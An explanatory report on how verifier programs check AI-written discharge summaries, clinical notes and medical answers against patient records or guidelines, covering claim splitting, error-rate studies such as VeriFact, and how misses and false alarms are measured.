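# Checking AI-Generated Medical Summaries and Scientific Answers for Unsupported Claims

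## What a verifier checks, and the two ways it can be wrong

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, now draft a good deal of medical text. They condense hospital stays into discharge summaries, turn recorded consultations into clinical notes (software that does this is called an AI scribe), and answer medical and scientific questions. They sometimes write statements that the source material does not support, and these read as fluently as the rest. One remedy is to have a second program compare each statement in the finished text with the source material.

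The *generator* is the model that wrote the text. The *verifier* is the program that checks the text, and it may be a single model or a pipeline of several steps. A *claim* is one statement from the text that a reader could check on its own, and the *source* is whatever the verifier checks the claim against.

A verifier checks whether a summary or note stays within the patient's record or the transcript of the consultation. It checks an answer to a medical or scientific question against a guideline or a research paper. For these answers, the verifier often has to find the right document first, and two respectable documents may disagree.

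A small made-up case shows the possible verdicts. Suppose a record contains three lines:

- 2 March: Admitted with pneumonia. Takes naproxen for knee pain.
- 4 March: Kidney function falling. Naproxen stopped for this reason.
- 7 March: Discharged home.

The generator writes, "The team stopped naproxen on 5 March because of falling kidney function and told the patient to avoid it in future." The record *supports* the claims that the team stopped naproxen and that falling kidney function was the reason. It *contradicts* the date and does *not address* the advice to the patient. A claim that the source contradicts or does not address is unsupported, and the verifier should flag it. Many papers call such a claim a hallucination, though their definitions differ. If the summary had left out the falling kidney function, that would be an omission, which a verifier cannot find if it checks only the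 claims in the summary.

### Supported is not the same as true

The advice about naproxen is good, and a doctor may well have given it, but nothing in the record shows that anyone did. A family doctor reading the summary would assume the conversation took place, so the verifier is right to flag the claim even if it is true.

The opposite case is worse because nothing warns the reader. If a nurse entered the wrong date in the record and the summary repeats it, the verifier will accept the claim. *VeriFact* (2025), which describes a system for checking text about a patient against that patient's electronic record, treats statements taken from the record as "known truths". A verifier has little else to check against, but this assumption gets weaker as AI-written text enters the records. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) added synthetic AI-written content to hospital records that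 predate language models, then had models summarize the altered records. Diagnoses that the original record did not support, hedged as possibilities, passed into the summaries, and standard quality metrics did not detect them. In a sample of 24 pairs of summaries, a clinician found ten such cases. The same clinician thought that only 14 of the 24 planted diagnoses were unsupported, so the experiment is better evidence that such errors can reach summaries than of how often they do. A verifier that compared one of these summaries with the altered record would find the diagnosis there and accept it.

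Checking against a source also differs from methods that measure only how consistent the generator's answers are. The best known of these is semantic entropy. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes asking the model the same question several times, grouping the answers by meaning (two answers belong together if each implies the other), and computing H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. In a five-answer example from *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), H is about 0.50 if four answers agree and one conflicts, and zero if all five agree. A high value suggests that the model is guessing. The calculation doesn't use a source, so it is useful when none is available, but it can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. If a generator writes "5 March" in all five answers,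 H is zero even when the date in the record is 4 March.

### How often unchecked text is wrong

The largest sentence-by-sentence count comes from a company that makes an AI scribe. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors compare 450 notes with the transcripts of mock consultations. A June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 generated the notes. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The reviewers marked 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) as hallucinated and judged 84 of those serious enough to change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They also found that 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) contained relevant information missing from the notes.

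All the authors worked for the vendor, Tortus AI. The average also covers 18 experiments of very uneven quality, with 25 notes in each. One setup, which had the model extract a list of facts before writing the note, produced 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total, while one of the best setups produced three.

By comparison, the error rates from the University of California, San Francisco look alarming. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, again in a June 2023 version, by having it summarize the doctor's note from each of 100 emergency visits. Emergency physicians in training found hallucinations in 42% of the summaries and omissions in 47%, and only a third had no errors.

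Most of the gap between 1.47% and 42% comes from the unit counted. Asgari and colleagues counted sentences with errors, while Williams and colleagues counted summaries with at least one error. The notes in the Asgari study were about 29 sentences long. If 1.47% of sentences are wrong and the errors fall at random, roughly 35% of notes that long will contain at least one, though the share would be lower if errors cluster in the worst notes. So the generators in the two studies may be fairly similar in reliability.

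The studies also classify errors differently. Williams and colleagues used "hallucination" only for information absent from the doctor's note and counted contradictions separately as inaccuracies, which appeared in 10% of summaries. Asgari and colleagues put both in one category. In 15 of the 48 San Francisco hallucinations that the reviewers described, the model had filled in words that the hospital had blanked out to protect privacy, which is more a problem with research data than in daily practice. Not all of these errors were harmless. In one summary, the model filled a gap with vertigo, "likely due to a stroke", when the patient had a migraine. Many other hallucinations were follow-up appointments, instructions and warnings about when to return. Like the naproxen advice, these often suited the patient but appeared nowhere in the note. If the filled-in gaps and follow-up advice are not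 counted as errors, the share of error-free summaries rises from 33% to 47%.

GPT-4 is now an old model, but Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report newer figures in *One note in three*. Between June and August 2026, they ran 142 recorded, simulated or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes. Claude Opus 5 searched the resulting notes for errors. It and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each suspected error, and another model broke ties. At least one error survived in 177 of 565 notes (31.3%). Two of the scribes wrote up physical examinations for consultations held by telephone. Another note replaced a patient's ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned.

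The 31.3% includes omissions, so it should not be compared with the 42% from San Francisco. It also includes names, sexes and dates that the scribes invented, some of which a linked patient record might have supplied. Without those invented details, the figure is 24.8%. The reviewing standard matters more. In a sample of 115 notes, the share with an error was 28% when the researchers told the reviewing model to refute whatever it could, and 97% when they asked it what a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The researchers sell evaluation tools, but they used none of their own products in the study and released the prompts and findings.

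With so much latitude in the method, published hallucination rates vary widely, from 1.47% to 61.6% according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarization. The rate also depends on the task. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) found no confirmed hallucinations in 135 letters asking insurers to approve a treatment, but the prompt supplied every fact the letters needed. According to the paper, incomplete records could give a worse result. Using a newer generator does not eliminate hallucinations. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) still counted 36 in the summaries that GPT-5 wrote for its test.

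Figures for answers are harder to compare because an answer draws on the model's general knowledge as well as the case it is given. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* tested six models on treatment advice for stroke. The mean hallucination rate was 33.6% when a model worked alone and 20.6% when several model agents divided the work, which is still high enough that the answers need checking.

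Doctors make errors too, and studies differ on whether they do better or worse than models. When Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from transcripts, the clinicians' notes contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's, but fewer omissions. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026), emergency physicians rated one-sentence patient summaries without knowing who wrote them. GPT-4o's summaries averaged 4.18 out of 5 for accuracy, and those written by the physicians' colleagues averaged 3.40. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital, where both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' versions and 85.3% of the AI versions. Even if a model is no worse than a doctor, a verifier is worth having if errors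 are frequent enough to matter and the clinician who signs the note can't be relied on to catch them all. The second condition is plausible, but Fox and colleagues point out that their study did not measure it.

### Misses and false alarms

A verifier can make two kinds of mistake. It can accept an unsupported claim, which is a *miss*, or flag a claim that the source supports, which is a *false alarm*. The table gives invented results for a verifier that has checked 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported.

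| | Unsupported claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier flags | 60 | 90 (false alarms) | 150 |
| Verifier accepts | 40 (misses) | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

These numbers give four measures. *Sensitivity*, which computer scientists usually call recall, is the share of unsupported claims that the verifier flags (60 of 100, or 60%). *Specificity* is the share of supported claims that it accepts (810 of 900, or 90%). *Precision* is the share of flagged claims that are unsupported (60 of 150, or 40%). The *error rate among accepted claims* is the share of accepted claims that are unsupported (40 of 850, or 4.7%). All four treat an unsupported claim as the positive case. Some papers treat a supported claim as the positive case instead, so their "recall" is what this section calls specificity.

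People easily confuse the error rate among accepted claims with the miss rate. This verifier misses 40% of the errors, yet only 4.7% of the claims it accepts are wrong, because most claims were correct to begin with. Before any checking, the error rate was already just 10%. A seller could truthfully advertise that more than 95% of accepted claims are correct, and a buyer might not guess that the verifier misses four in ten errors.

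Precision matters most to the person who has to review the flags. At 40% precision, three out of five flags are false alarms on average, and precision drops further as errors become rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity don't change. No single measure is enough, since a verifier that flags everything has perfect sensitivity and one that accepts everything has perfect specificity. Which mistake is worse depends on the use. A miss leaves a wrong dose in a note that has apparently passed a check, while a false alarm wastes a clinician's time or, if software rewrites flagged text automatically, may remove a correct fact.

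The scribe study by Fox and colleagues shows that a verifier can have high precision and still miss real errors. A physician coauthor reviewed 21 of the errors that the reviewing models had upheld and agreed with 20, and an outside clinician agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. Precision was therefore high, though the samples were small. But the samples also included, unmarked, 13 candidates that the models had rated important and then rejected. The clinicians judged all 13 to be real errors, so by their standard the models had wrongly rejected them. The clinicians may simply have been inclined to agree with whatever they were shown, since between them they turned down only one of 46 items. The samples also can't be used to calculate the sensitivity of the whole procedure, because they exclude any error that the first search never proposed.

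## Splitting a text into claims

The naproxen sentence in the previous section contained four claims, which received three different verdicts. A verifier that gave the sentence one verdict would have to flag all of it, leaving the clinician to work out which part was wrong. Most pipelines therefore start by splitting the text into smaller statements, usually with a language model, and check each one separately.

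The easiest way to split a text is into sentences. A more common unit is the *atomic claim*, which links one subject to one object through one relation, as in "the patient had a history of atrial fibrillation". *VeriFact* tried both. Its pipeline cuts a text into passages of about 100 words or fewer, breaking where the topic shifts. It then either splits each passage into sentences with an ordinary sentence splitter or uses a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to list its atomic claims. The prompt requires claims that together cover everything in the passage and each make sense in isolation, so the model has to replace "he" with "the patient".

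One of the model-written summaries in that paper describes a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. Llama split its six sentences into 30 atomic claims. The first sentence produced nine: his age and sex, the diagnosis, three symptoms and four earlier illnesses. The system compared the claims with the man's record and accepted 27. It flagged the vomiting, a history of heart muscle disease, and the reason given for putting him on a ventilator.

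Results like these usually end up as a single score:

score = supported claims ÷ all claims

Min and colleagues popularized this method with FActScore (2023), which they tested on ChatGPT's biographies of people with Wikipedia pages. In the man's summary, 27 of the 30 claims are supported, a score of 90%. The three flagged claims come from two of the six sentences, so if we score by sentence and count a partly supported sentence as unsupported, the score is 4 ÷ 6, or 67%.

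The score also gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong dose lowers it no more than a wrong symptom. A generator can also raise its score by writing less, as Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) point out in *TriQua*. Some later methods set a target number of facts and penalize answers that fall short, but somebody has to choose that number. Papers often call the score "precision", which is confusing because it describes the generator's text, not the verifier's flags.

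To compare sentences with atomic claims, the *VeriFact* researchers built a dataset called VeriFact-BHC. (BHC stands for "brief hospital course", the narrative part of a discharge summary.) It has two narratives for each of 100 patients, one by a clinician and one by Llama. These narratives yielded 4,182 sentences or 9,108 atomic claims, about 2.2 claims per sentence. A language model then picked out items that could not be called true or false, namely instructions, questions, fragments and statements too vague to judge, and a clinician reviewed its choices. In the human-written narratives, 19.8% of the sentences could not be called true or false, compared with 0.4% of the atomic claims.

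Clinicians often write in lists and half-sentences. A sentence splitter leaves these unchanged, while a language model rewrites them as full statements. Llama's narratives had few failures whether they were split into sentences or atomic claims, because models tend to write complete sentences. The main advantage of atomic claims for AI-written text is therefore that each gets its own verdict. The 19.8% matters more for the patient's record, which people wrote and which the system splits the same way before searching it. Clinicians also agreed with one another more often about atomic claims than about sentences.

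### Errors the splitter makes

A claim can pass that test and still misstate the text it came from. One of Llama's summaries listed a chest X-ray, an ECG, CT scans and a transthoracic echocardiogram that "showed no evidence of acute cardiopulmonary process, endocarditis, or orbital cellulitis". Endocarditis is an infection of the heart's lining, and orbital cellulitis is an infection in the eye socket. A reader understands that the tests ruled out the three conditions between them. The splitter, however, matched individual tests with individual conditions, and one of its claims was that the echocardiogram showed no orbital cellulitis, even though an echocardiogram is an ultrasound of the heart and can't show anything about the eye.

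Four tests and three conditions allow 12 such pairings, and the original sentence doesn't specify any particular one. A verifier that looks for this claim in the record should flag it, giving the clinician a false alarm about a sentence that may be correct. The 0.4% failure rate does not include errors of this kind, because the claim about the echocardiogram is a complete statement that could be true or false.

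A splitter can also hide an error by correcting it. The worked example in the *VeriFact* prompt states that Einstein won the Nobel prize in 1968. His prize was for 1921, but the sample output keeps 1968, as it should. If the splitter changed the date to 1921, the verifier would accept the corrected claim, and the error would stay in the original text. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) tries to prevent this by having the model copy each claim word for word, but copied claims keep pronouns such as "he", so some may not make sense by themselves.

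These problems seem to be rare in simple text. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of its authors read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 non-medical answers. Only one claim misstated the answer it came from. Another 13 (3.2%) were accurate but could not be understood without the surrounding text.

### Conditions, hedges and advice

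Biographies are an easy case because most of their facts hold without qualification, but medical advice often depends on a condition. Suppose a guideline limits the diabetes drug metformin to 2,000 mg a day, or 1,000 mg for patients whose eGFR (a blood-test estimate of kidney function) is between 30 and 45. The generator writes, "If your eGFR is between 30 and 45, take no more than 1,000 mg of metformin a day." This matches the guideline, but whether the checker marks it as supported depends on how the splitter handles the "if".

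| What happens to the condition | Resulting claim | Verdict against the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| The splitter keeps it | A patient with an eGFR between 30 and 45 should take no more than 1,000 mg of metformin a day. | Supported |
| The splitter drops it | The patient should take no more than 1,000 mg of metformin a day. | Contradicted: the usual limit is 2,000 mg |
| The splitter turns it into a fact | The patient's eGFR is between 30 and 45. | Not addressed |

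The last two rows are false alarms, and if software "corrected" the dose to 2,000 mg, the advice would become dangerous for the patients it was about. Dropping a condition can also cause a miss. "You can take 2,000 mg of metformin a day even if your eGFR is 35" contradicts the guideline, but without the eGFR condition it matches the usual limit.

Hedges and negations get lost in the same way. A source could support "may cause a rash" without supporting "causes a rash". Several recent prompts deal with this explicitly. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) reduces each claim to a subject, a relation and an object, and puts the qualification inside the relation, as in "Drug A", "reduces X when", "taken with food". The prompt in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) tells the model to split sentences that contain several facts but to preserve negation, uncertainty, values and dates.

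Advice raises a different problem because an instruction is neither true nor false. Under *VeriFact*'s definition, "Take metoprolol 100 mg once a day" isn't a valid claim. *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests models that explain hospital discharges to patients, more usefully treats an instruction as right or wrong for a particular patient. In its prompt, a sentence that gives this dose and warns against stopping the drug abruptly counts as two claims, while reassurances such as "let's take it slow" count as none. Two verifiers could therefore extract different numbers of claims from the same conversation.

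Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2026), in *MedScore*, designed a pipeline for medical answers of this kind, and released a first version in 2025. They argue that developers had tested earlier splitters mostly on formulaic text such as biographies, whereas medical answers are conversational, often hypothetical and partly subjective. The pipeline works in three steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into facts, following a prompt adapted to medical answers, and keeps the conditions on which each fact depends.
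2. A verifier checks each fact against a collection of medical texts.
3. The share of supported facts becomes the score.

Users can replace the prompt, the collection or the model.

In the best case, MedScore extracted three times as many valid facts as existing methods, with fewer invented facts and vague references. It produced fewer invalid claims than FActScore and covered more of the answer than VeriScore, a later method that keeps details such as time and place attached to each claim. The number of valid facts doesn't measure whether the verifier then judged them correctly.

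The final score varied substantially with the splitting method, the collection of texts and the language model. A factuality score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper specifies all three, and scores from different pipelines aren't comparable.

The choice of source alone can change the score greatly, as Afzal, Vladika and Matthes (2025) found in *FActBench*. They had six models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, summarize medical research articles, and split the summaries into atomic facts as FActScore does. Checking against Wikipedia alone gave an average score of 54.8 out of 100. The average was 96.9 when GPT-4o mini checked the facts against the article first and looked in Wikipedia only for those that failed. It was 83.5 when each fact also had to pass a check by a second, smaller model. Annotators with a medical background rated a sample of 20 summaries and gave an average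 of 84.0.

The score is low mostly because Wikipedia leaves out the detailed findings of most research papers. The stricter two-model rule looks excellent here, but it did badly on answers that the models wrote without a source document, scoring them 31.3 when the annotators scored them 62.7.

### How much to keep together

An atomic claim may be too small a unit if a statement needs its condition. *MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger unit called a snippet, which is a group of clauses that depend on one another, such as a lab value and its reference range, or a diagnosis and the findings behind it. Physicians had already labeled 5,755 atomic claims from 276 answers to medical questions as true or false, and annotators regrouped these claims into 2,524 snippets. Six language models then judged each unit from their own knowledge, without a source.

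The researchers measured F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only if precision and sensitivity are both high. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, F1 for detecting false statements rose from 0.321 on atomic claims to 0.431 on snippets. The other five models also did better on snippets, though the difference was not statistically significant for the two weakest. Even 0.431 is poor, since a verifier would get that score if it caught 43% of the errors and 57% of its flags were false alarms.

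Among the snippets that joined several claims, the gain was largest where one clause was the cause or condition of another. This makes sense because "A because B" can be false even when A and B are both true. In the summary for the man with the infected bile duct, he was intubated (given the breathing tube needed for a ventilator) because of worsening septic shock, but according to the nursing notes, the team had intubated him for a procedure. Llama happened to keep the reason when it split the sentence, so the verifier caught the error. If the claim had been just "The patient was intubated", the record would have supported it.

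Rewriting the atomic claims for clarity, without grouping them, recovered about a quarter of the gain on the multi-claim snippets, so most of the gain came from grouping. A bigger reservation is that people drew the snippet boundaries. When GPT-5.4 grouped the claims automatically, it judged the resulting snippets almost as well as the human-drawn ones (0.429), but four of the other five models did worse on them than on atomic claims. Showing the judge the question and full answer alongside each claim also reduced or reversed the advantage of snippets for weaker models. With a weaker verifier, supplying that context might be safer than switching from atomic claims to snippets.

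Checking snippets instead of atomic claims takes fewer verifier calls, but producing the snippets also costs money. The whole process cost 19.1% more than checking atomic claims when GPT-5.4 did the splitting, and 34.1% less when the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B did it.

Splitting can also separate a claim from the patient it concerns. The annotators labeled every snippet twice, once as a general medical statement and once for the specific patient or question, and the labels differed for 124 snippets (4.9%). Most of these came from questions about a specific patient, where a reasonable recommendation can be wrong for that person, and a verifier that sees only the recommendation cannot detect the error.

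Liu and colleagues propose a compromise that extracts a core statement and attaches details such as dates, places and conditions as separate "qualifiers". For the metformin advice, the core would be the 1,000 mg limit and the qualifier would be the eGFR range. The verifier marks which part is wrong, and the score counts each part separately, so a correct limit with the wrong range would get half credit. The marking would help a clinician find the error, but half credit seems generous for a dose limit that applies to the wrong patients. On 157 biographies, the method's scores differed from human scores by about 0.08 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.09 for VeriScore. The improvement is small, and the biographies are much simpler than medical advice.

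Larger units can also cause errors. In an error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that when a statement with several parts was left whole, the verifier tended to accept it on evidence for only some of them. Studies disagree about whether splitting improves fact-checking at all. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers the plausible hypothesis that splitting helps only if the pipeline has evidence that matches each smaller claim and judges each one reliably. Otherwise, mistakes about the parts would carry over into the overall verdict.

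## Checking a hospital summary against the patient's record

After splitting a summary into claims, a verifier has to find the lines of the record relevant to each claim. This is difficult because hospital records are long and repetitive. The 100 patients in the VeriFact test had a median of 25 notes each, typically about 375 words long, and clinicians often copy text from one note into the next.

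*VeriFact*, from Stanford, handles this in four steps:

1. The system splits every note in the record the same way as the summary, into sentences or atomic claims. It stores each resulting fact with its date and the type of note it came from.
2. For each claim in the summary, it searches the stored facts twice. One search looks for similar meaning, by turning texts into lists of numbers and comparing them. The other looks for shared words.
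3. A re-ranking model reads the claim alongside each fact that the searches found and scores how relevant the fact is. The best 5 to 50 facts go to the judge.
4. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, reads the claim with these facts and returns a verdict and a short reason.

The prompt instructs the judge to check first whether the facts address the claim at all. If they don't, the verdict is "Not Addressed". If they fully support the claim, the verdict is "Supported". Any other claim is "Not Supported", whether the record partly supports it or contradicts it.

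One example is the claim from the previous section that a patient needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. The search retrieved several facts from a nursing note: the team had intubated the patient "for the procedure", he had returned to intensive care with the tube in place, and staff had removed it shortly afterwards. None of these facts explicitly rules out septic shock as the reason, but the note gave a different one, so the judge returned "Not Supported" with that explanation.

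The reasons are useful to a clinician reviewing flags, but they can be wrong even when the verdict is right. A worked example in the judge's prompt rejects a claim of poorly controlled diabetes because the patient's hemoglobin A1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was 6.8%, "which is within normal range". That level is above the usual 6.5% threshold for diagnosing diabetes, though it suggests good control in someone who already has the disease.

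### Agreement with clinicians

The researchers drew their patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymized intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. The clinicians' and Llama's narratives described in the previous section yielded 13,290 sentences and atomic claims. Three clinicians from a group of 25 coauthors checked each statement against the record without knowing who had written it. The checking took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per verdict. The majority vote became the reference label. For 478 statements, the three clinicians gave three different verdicts, so two more clinicians reviewed them, and a third helped settle any remaining disagreement.

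| Text checked | Agreement between pairs of clinicians | VeriFact's agreement with the reference labels | The same, with the two negative verdicts merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written, atomic claims | 88.5% | 88.8% | 89.3% |
| Model-written, sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% | 92.8% |
| Human-written, atomic claims | 73.3% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Human-written, sentences | 66.6% | 66.8% | 78.5% |

VeriFact's figures come from the 2025 preprint and are probably a little optimistic, because they are the best from 72 combinations of settings, chosen on the same statements used to score them. The final study appeared in *NEJM AI* in December 2025. The dataset released to match it, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), has 13,070 statements and includes verdicts from other judges, including versions of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1. Other judges matter because in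 the preprint Llama wrote the summaries, split them into statements and judged them, so a misreading that led it to write an error could also lead it to accept one.

VeriFact's 92.7% and the clinicians' 88.5% are not directly comparable, although the preprint's abstract compares them and suggests that the system outperforms the average clinician at this task. The 92.7% is for sentences, and the 88.5% is for atomic claims. VeriFact's verdicts are also compared with a majority vote, which removes many individual mistakes, while each clinician's verdicts are compared with those of another clinician, who is also fallible.

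A fairer comparison would score the clinicians against the majority vote too. If we ignore cases where all three clinicians differ, the average clinician matches the majority in (1 + P) ÷ 2 of cases, where P is the average rate at which two clinicians agree. This gives about 94% for atomic claims and 92% for sentences. These figures somewhat overstate the clinicians' accuracy, since each one's own vote helped to form the majority. Even so, VeriFact looks roughly as good as a clinician on sentences and probably worse on atomic claims.

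*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* used a more even-handed design, comparing both a jury of language models and a single physician with the majority verdict of seven physicians. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.81 for the jury and 0.67 for the physician. However, the task was different, because they had to decide whether a summary contained key facts that clinicians had listed in advance.

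### How well VeriFact finds errors

Overall agreement is a poor measure of how well a program detects errors when errors are rare. If 7% of claims are unsupported, a program that marks every claim as supported matches the labels 93% of the time, which is higher than VeriFact's agreement on atomic claims.

The preprint also reports Gwet's AC1, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, and the two published measures together allow a rough calculation of how well VeriFact finds errors. With the negative verdicts merged, so that each claim is either supported or unsupported,

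AC1 = (A − E) ÷ (1 − E), where E = 2q(1 − q)

Here A is the overall agreement, and q is the share of claims marked unsupported, averaged over VeriFact and the reference labels. Solving for q gives the F1 score for detecting unsupported claims:

F1 = 1 − (1 − A) ÷ 2q

For atomic claims in model-written summaries, A is 0.893 and AC1 is 0.88. Allowing for rounding, q is between about 5% and 8%, and F1 is at most about 0.34. If precision and sensitivity were equal, an F1 of 0.34 would mean that VeriFact caught a third of the unsupported claims and that two-thirds of its flags were false alarms. For sentences, rounding leaves a wider range of possible values, but F1 can't be much above 0.6.

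The same calculation gives about 0.72 for atomic claims in human-written text, even though overall agreement there was ten points lower. Unsupported claims were far more common in that text (q is about 37%), so a given rate of false alarms lowers precision less. A system with higher overall agreement is therefore not necessarily better at finding errors, particularly if the systems being compared were tested on different kinds of text.

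### Why clinicians disagreed about errors

The reference labels are also least certain for possible errors. Pairs of clinicians agreed only 31% to 34% of the time on statements that at least one clinician had marked "Not Supported", and 31% to 51% of the time on statements that at least one had marked "Not Addressed". Much of the gap between these figures and the 88.5% agreement for atomic claims in model-written text comes from how the researchers selected the statements.

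Three clinicians form three pairs. All three pairs agree if the verdict is unanimous, one pair agrees if the vote is two to one, and none agree if all three verdicts differ. Selecting only statements with at least one negative verdict removes every statement that the clinicians unanimously called supported, and most of the agreement was on those statements.

Suppose three clinicians check a summary in which every statement is supported, and each wrongly rejects 2% of the statements at random. Any two of them will agree on about 96% of all statements. Among statements that at least one of the three rejected, any two will agree on only about 33%, because nearly all of these were rejected by only one clinician, so only one of the three possible pairs agrees.

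If the summaries had contained many obvious errors, all three clinicians would have rejected them, and agreement on the selected statements would have been much higher. Figures of 31% to 34% mean that clinicians were seldom unanimous that a statement was "Not Supported". They agreed more often that the record did not address a statement in the human-written narratives, where roughly a fifth to a quarter of the statements with any "Not Addressed" verdict received it from all three clinicians.

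Many of the error labels for model-written text must therefore come from two-to-one votes. In some of those cases, the outvoted clinician may have been the only one who found the relevant line. This makes any estimate of VeriFact's sensitivity uncertain, including the calculation above.

### What the search changed

The number of facts shown to the judge had the largest effect on agreement. With re-ranking and a search of the whole record, going from 5 facts to 50 raised agreement from 70.9% to 88.8% for atomic claims in model-written summaries, and from 72.8% to 92.7% for sentences. The judge can use only the facts the search finds, so it rejects a correct claim when the supporting fact is missing.

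Most of the improvement seems to have come from removing such false alarms. At its weakest settings, which used 5 facts, searched by meaning alone and covered one admission, VeriFact agreed with the labels on only 62.0% of atomic claims. The AC1 calculation above gives a q of about 23% for those settings and at most 8% for the best ones. Since the reference labels stayed the same, the share of claims that VeriFact flagged must have fallen by roughly 30 percentage points.

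However, VeriFact seems to have caught fewer unsupported claims at its best settings. Those it correctly flagged made up less than 3% of all claims, compared with about 4% at the weakest settings. A judge given more facts has more chances to find the right one, but also more chances to accept one that only looks close enough. The gain in agreement is still large, but the setting with the highest agreement may not be the safest for a hospital that cares mainly about missed errors.

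The other settings mattered less:

- **Search method.** At 50 facts, adding the word search and re-ranking raised agreement on atomic claims only from 87.6% to 88.8%. These steps helped more when the judge saw few facts. For sentences at 5 facts, they raised agreement from 64.5% to 72.8%.
- **Scope.** Searching the whole record instead of the current admission raised agreement from 83.6% to 88.8% for atomic claims. This is a little surprising, because Llama had written its summaries from the current admission's notes alone.
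- **Order.** The researchers concluded that the order of the facts made no clear difference. For atomic claims, though, listing them by date gave 88.8% and listing them by relevance gave 86.0%, a bigger gap than re-ranking produced at 50 facts. For sentences, relevance order did slightly better.

For model-written text, agreement was still rising at 50 facts, the most the hardware allowed. Sentences may have done better partly because 50 sentences contain more information than 50 atomic claims.

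### Why human-written text scored worse

VeriFact agreed with the labels much less often on the clinicians' own narratives, mainly because the clinicians knew things the test record left out. MIMIC-III has notes from intensive care and reports on scans and heart tests, but it lacks notes from ordinary wards, the emergency department and outpatient clinics. No record would include everything a doctor discussed at the bedside.

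*Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (November 2026) measured this gap with a pipeline called FAIRSUMEVAL. For each of 200 MIMIC-III admissions, the pipeline took three discharge summaries, one written by the physician, one by Llama 3.3 70B, and one by Med42, a model specialized for medicine. It split each summary into atomic facts and looked for those facts in the notes that the two models had received. The notes supported only 18.8% of the physicians' 33,522 facts, compared with 65.4% of Llama's and 63.5% of Med42's.

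The four in five physicians' facts that lacked support in the notes aren't necessarily wrong. A discharge summary includes decisions made on the last day, such as medication changes and follow-up plans, which may not appear in any earlier note. The study also left out laboratory results and medication orders that the hospital stored outside the notes. For 86 admissions, the notes were too long for the models, so the researchers kept the earliest ones and cut the rest. These cuts weren't the main cause of the low support, since the supported share of physicians' facts was even lower, at 14.3%, in the 114 admissions with complete notes.

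The models' figures are harder to excuse because the notes were their only source of information about the patient. A third of their facts lacked support, which must be due to inference, general medical knowledge, invention or mistakes by the verifier. The study doesn't separate these causes, and an unsupported fact may still be clinically reasonable.

FAIRSUMEVAL gives its judge, GPT-OSS 120B, up to 96,000 characters of notes at a time instead of searching for evidence first, as VeriFact does. To accept a fact, the judge must find support for every meaningful detail and copy the exact words that provide it. A clinician can check an accepted fact quickly by reading the quotation, but still has to search the record to check a rejected fact, which comes with no quotation.

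In a small validation, five clinicians each judged four facts, and they agreed with the pipeline on 19 of the 20. With so few facts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 99%. The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.6 check 797 facts without seeing the pipeline's verdicts. Its verdicts matched 89.9% of the pipeline's "supported" verdicts and 86.0% of the "not supported" ones. If those rates hold for summaries like Llama's, sensitivity is about 82% and specificity about 92%. These are much better than the results calculated for VeriFact, but they measure agreement with another language model, and the two models could make the same mistakes.

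The gap between what clinicians know and what the record contains will also affect everyday use. If a doctor corrects an AI-written draft by adding something the patient said that morning, the verifier will flag the addition because it is not in the record. *VeriFact* predicts that such edits would lower agreement on atomic claims from 88.8% toward the 79.2% seen for human-written text.

A verifier could make these flags less annoying by separating claims that conflict with the record from claims that the record doesn't address, which the doctor could dismiss quickly. VeriFact is poor at this distinction and tends to answer "Not Supported" where clinicians would choose "Not Addressed". In the summary with the septic-shock error, for example, it marked a history of heart muscle disease as "Not Supported", although the reason it gave was that the condition never appeared in the facts. Merging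 the two verdicts raised agreement on human-written text by 10 to 15 points.

### When the record itself is wrong

VeriFact treats the record as true, but records contain misdiagnoses and misunderstandings. When a clinician corrects a mistake in a new note, the old note usually stays in the record, and the search can still retrieve it.

A record can also mislead the verifier even if every entry was true when it was written. In the naproxen example at the start of this report, the entry for 2 March lists naproxen as a current medicine, and the entry for 4 March records that the team stopped it. If a discharge summary lists naproxen as current, the first entry appears to support the claim. The judge is given the dates, so it may identify the first entry as obsolete, but only if the search also retrieves the second.

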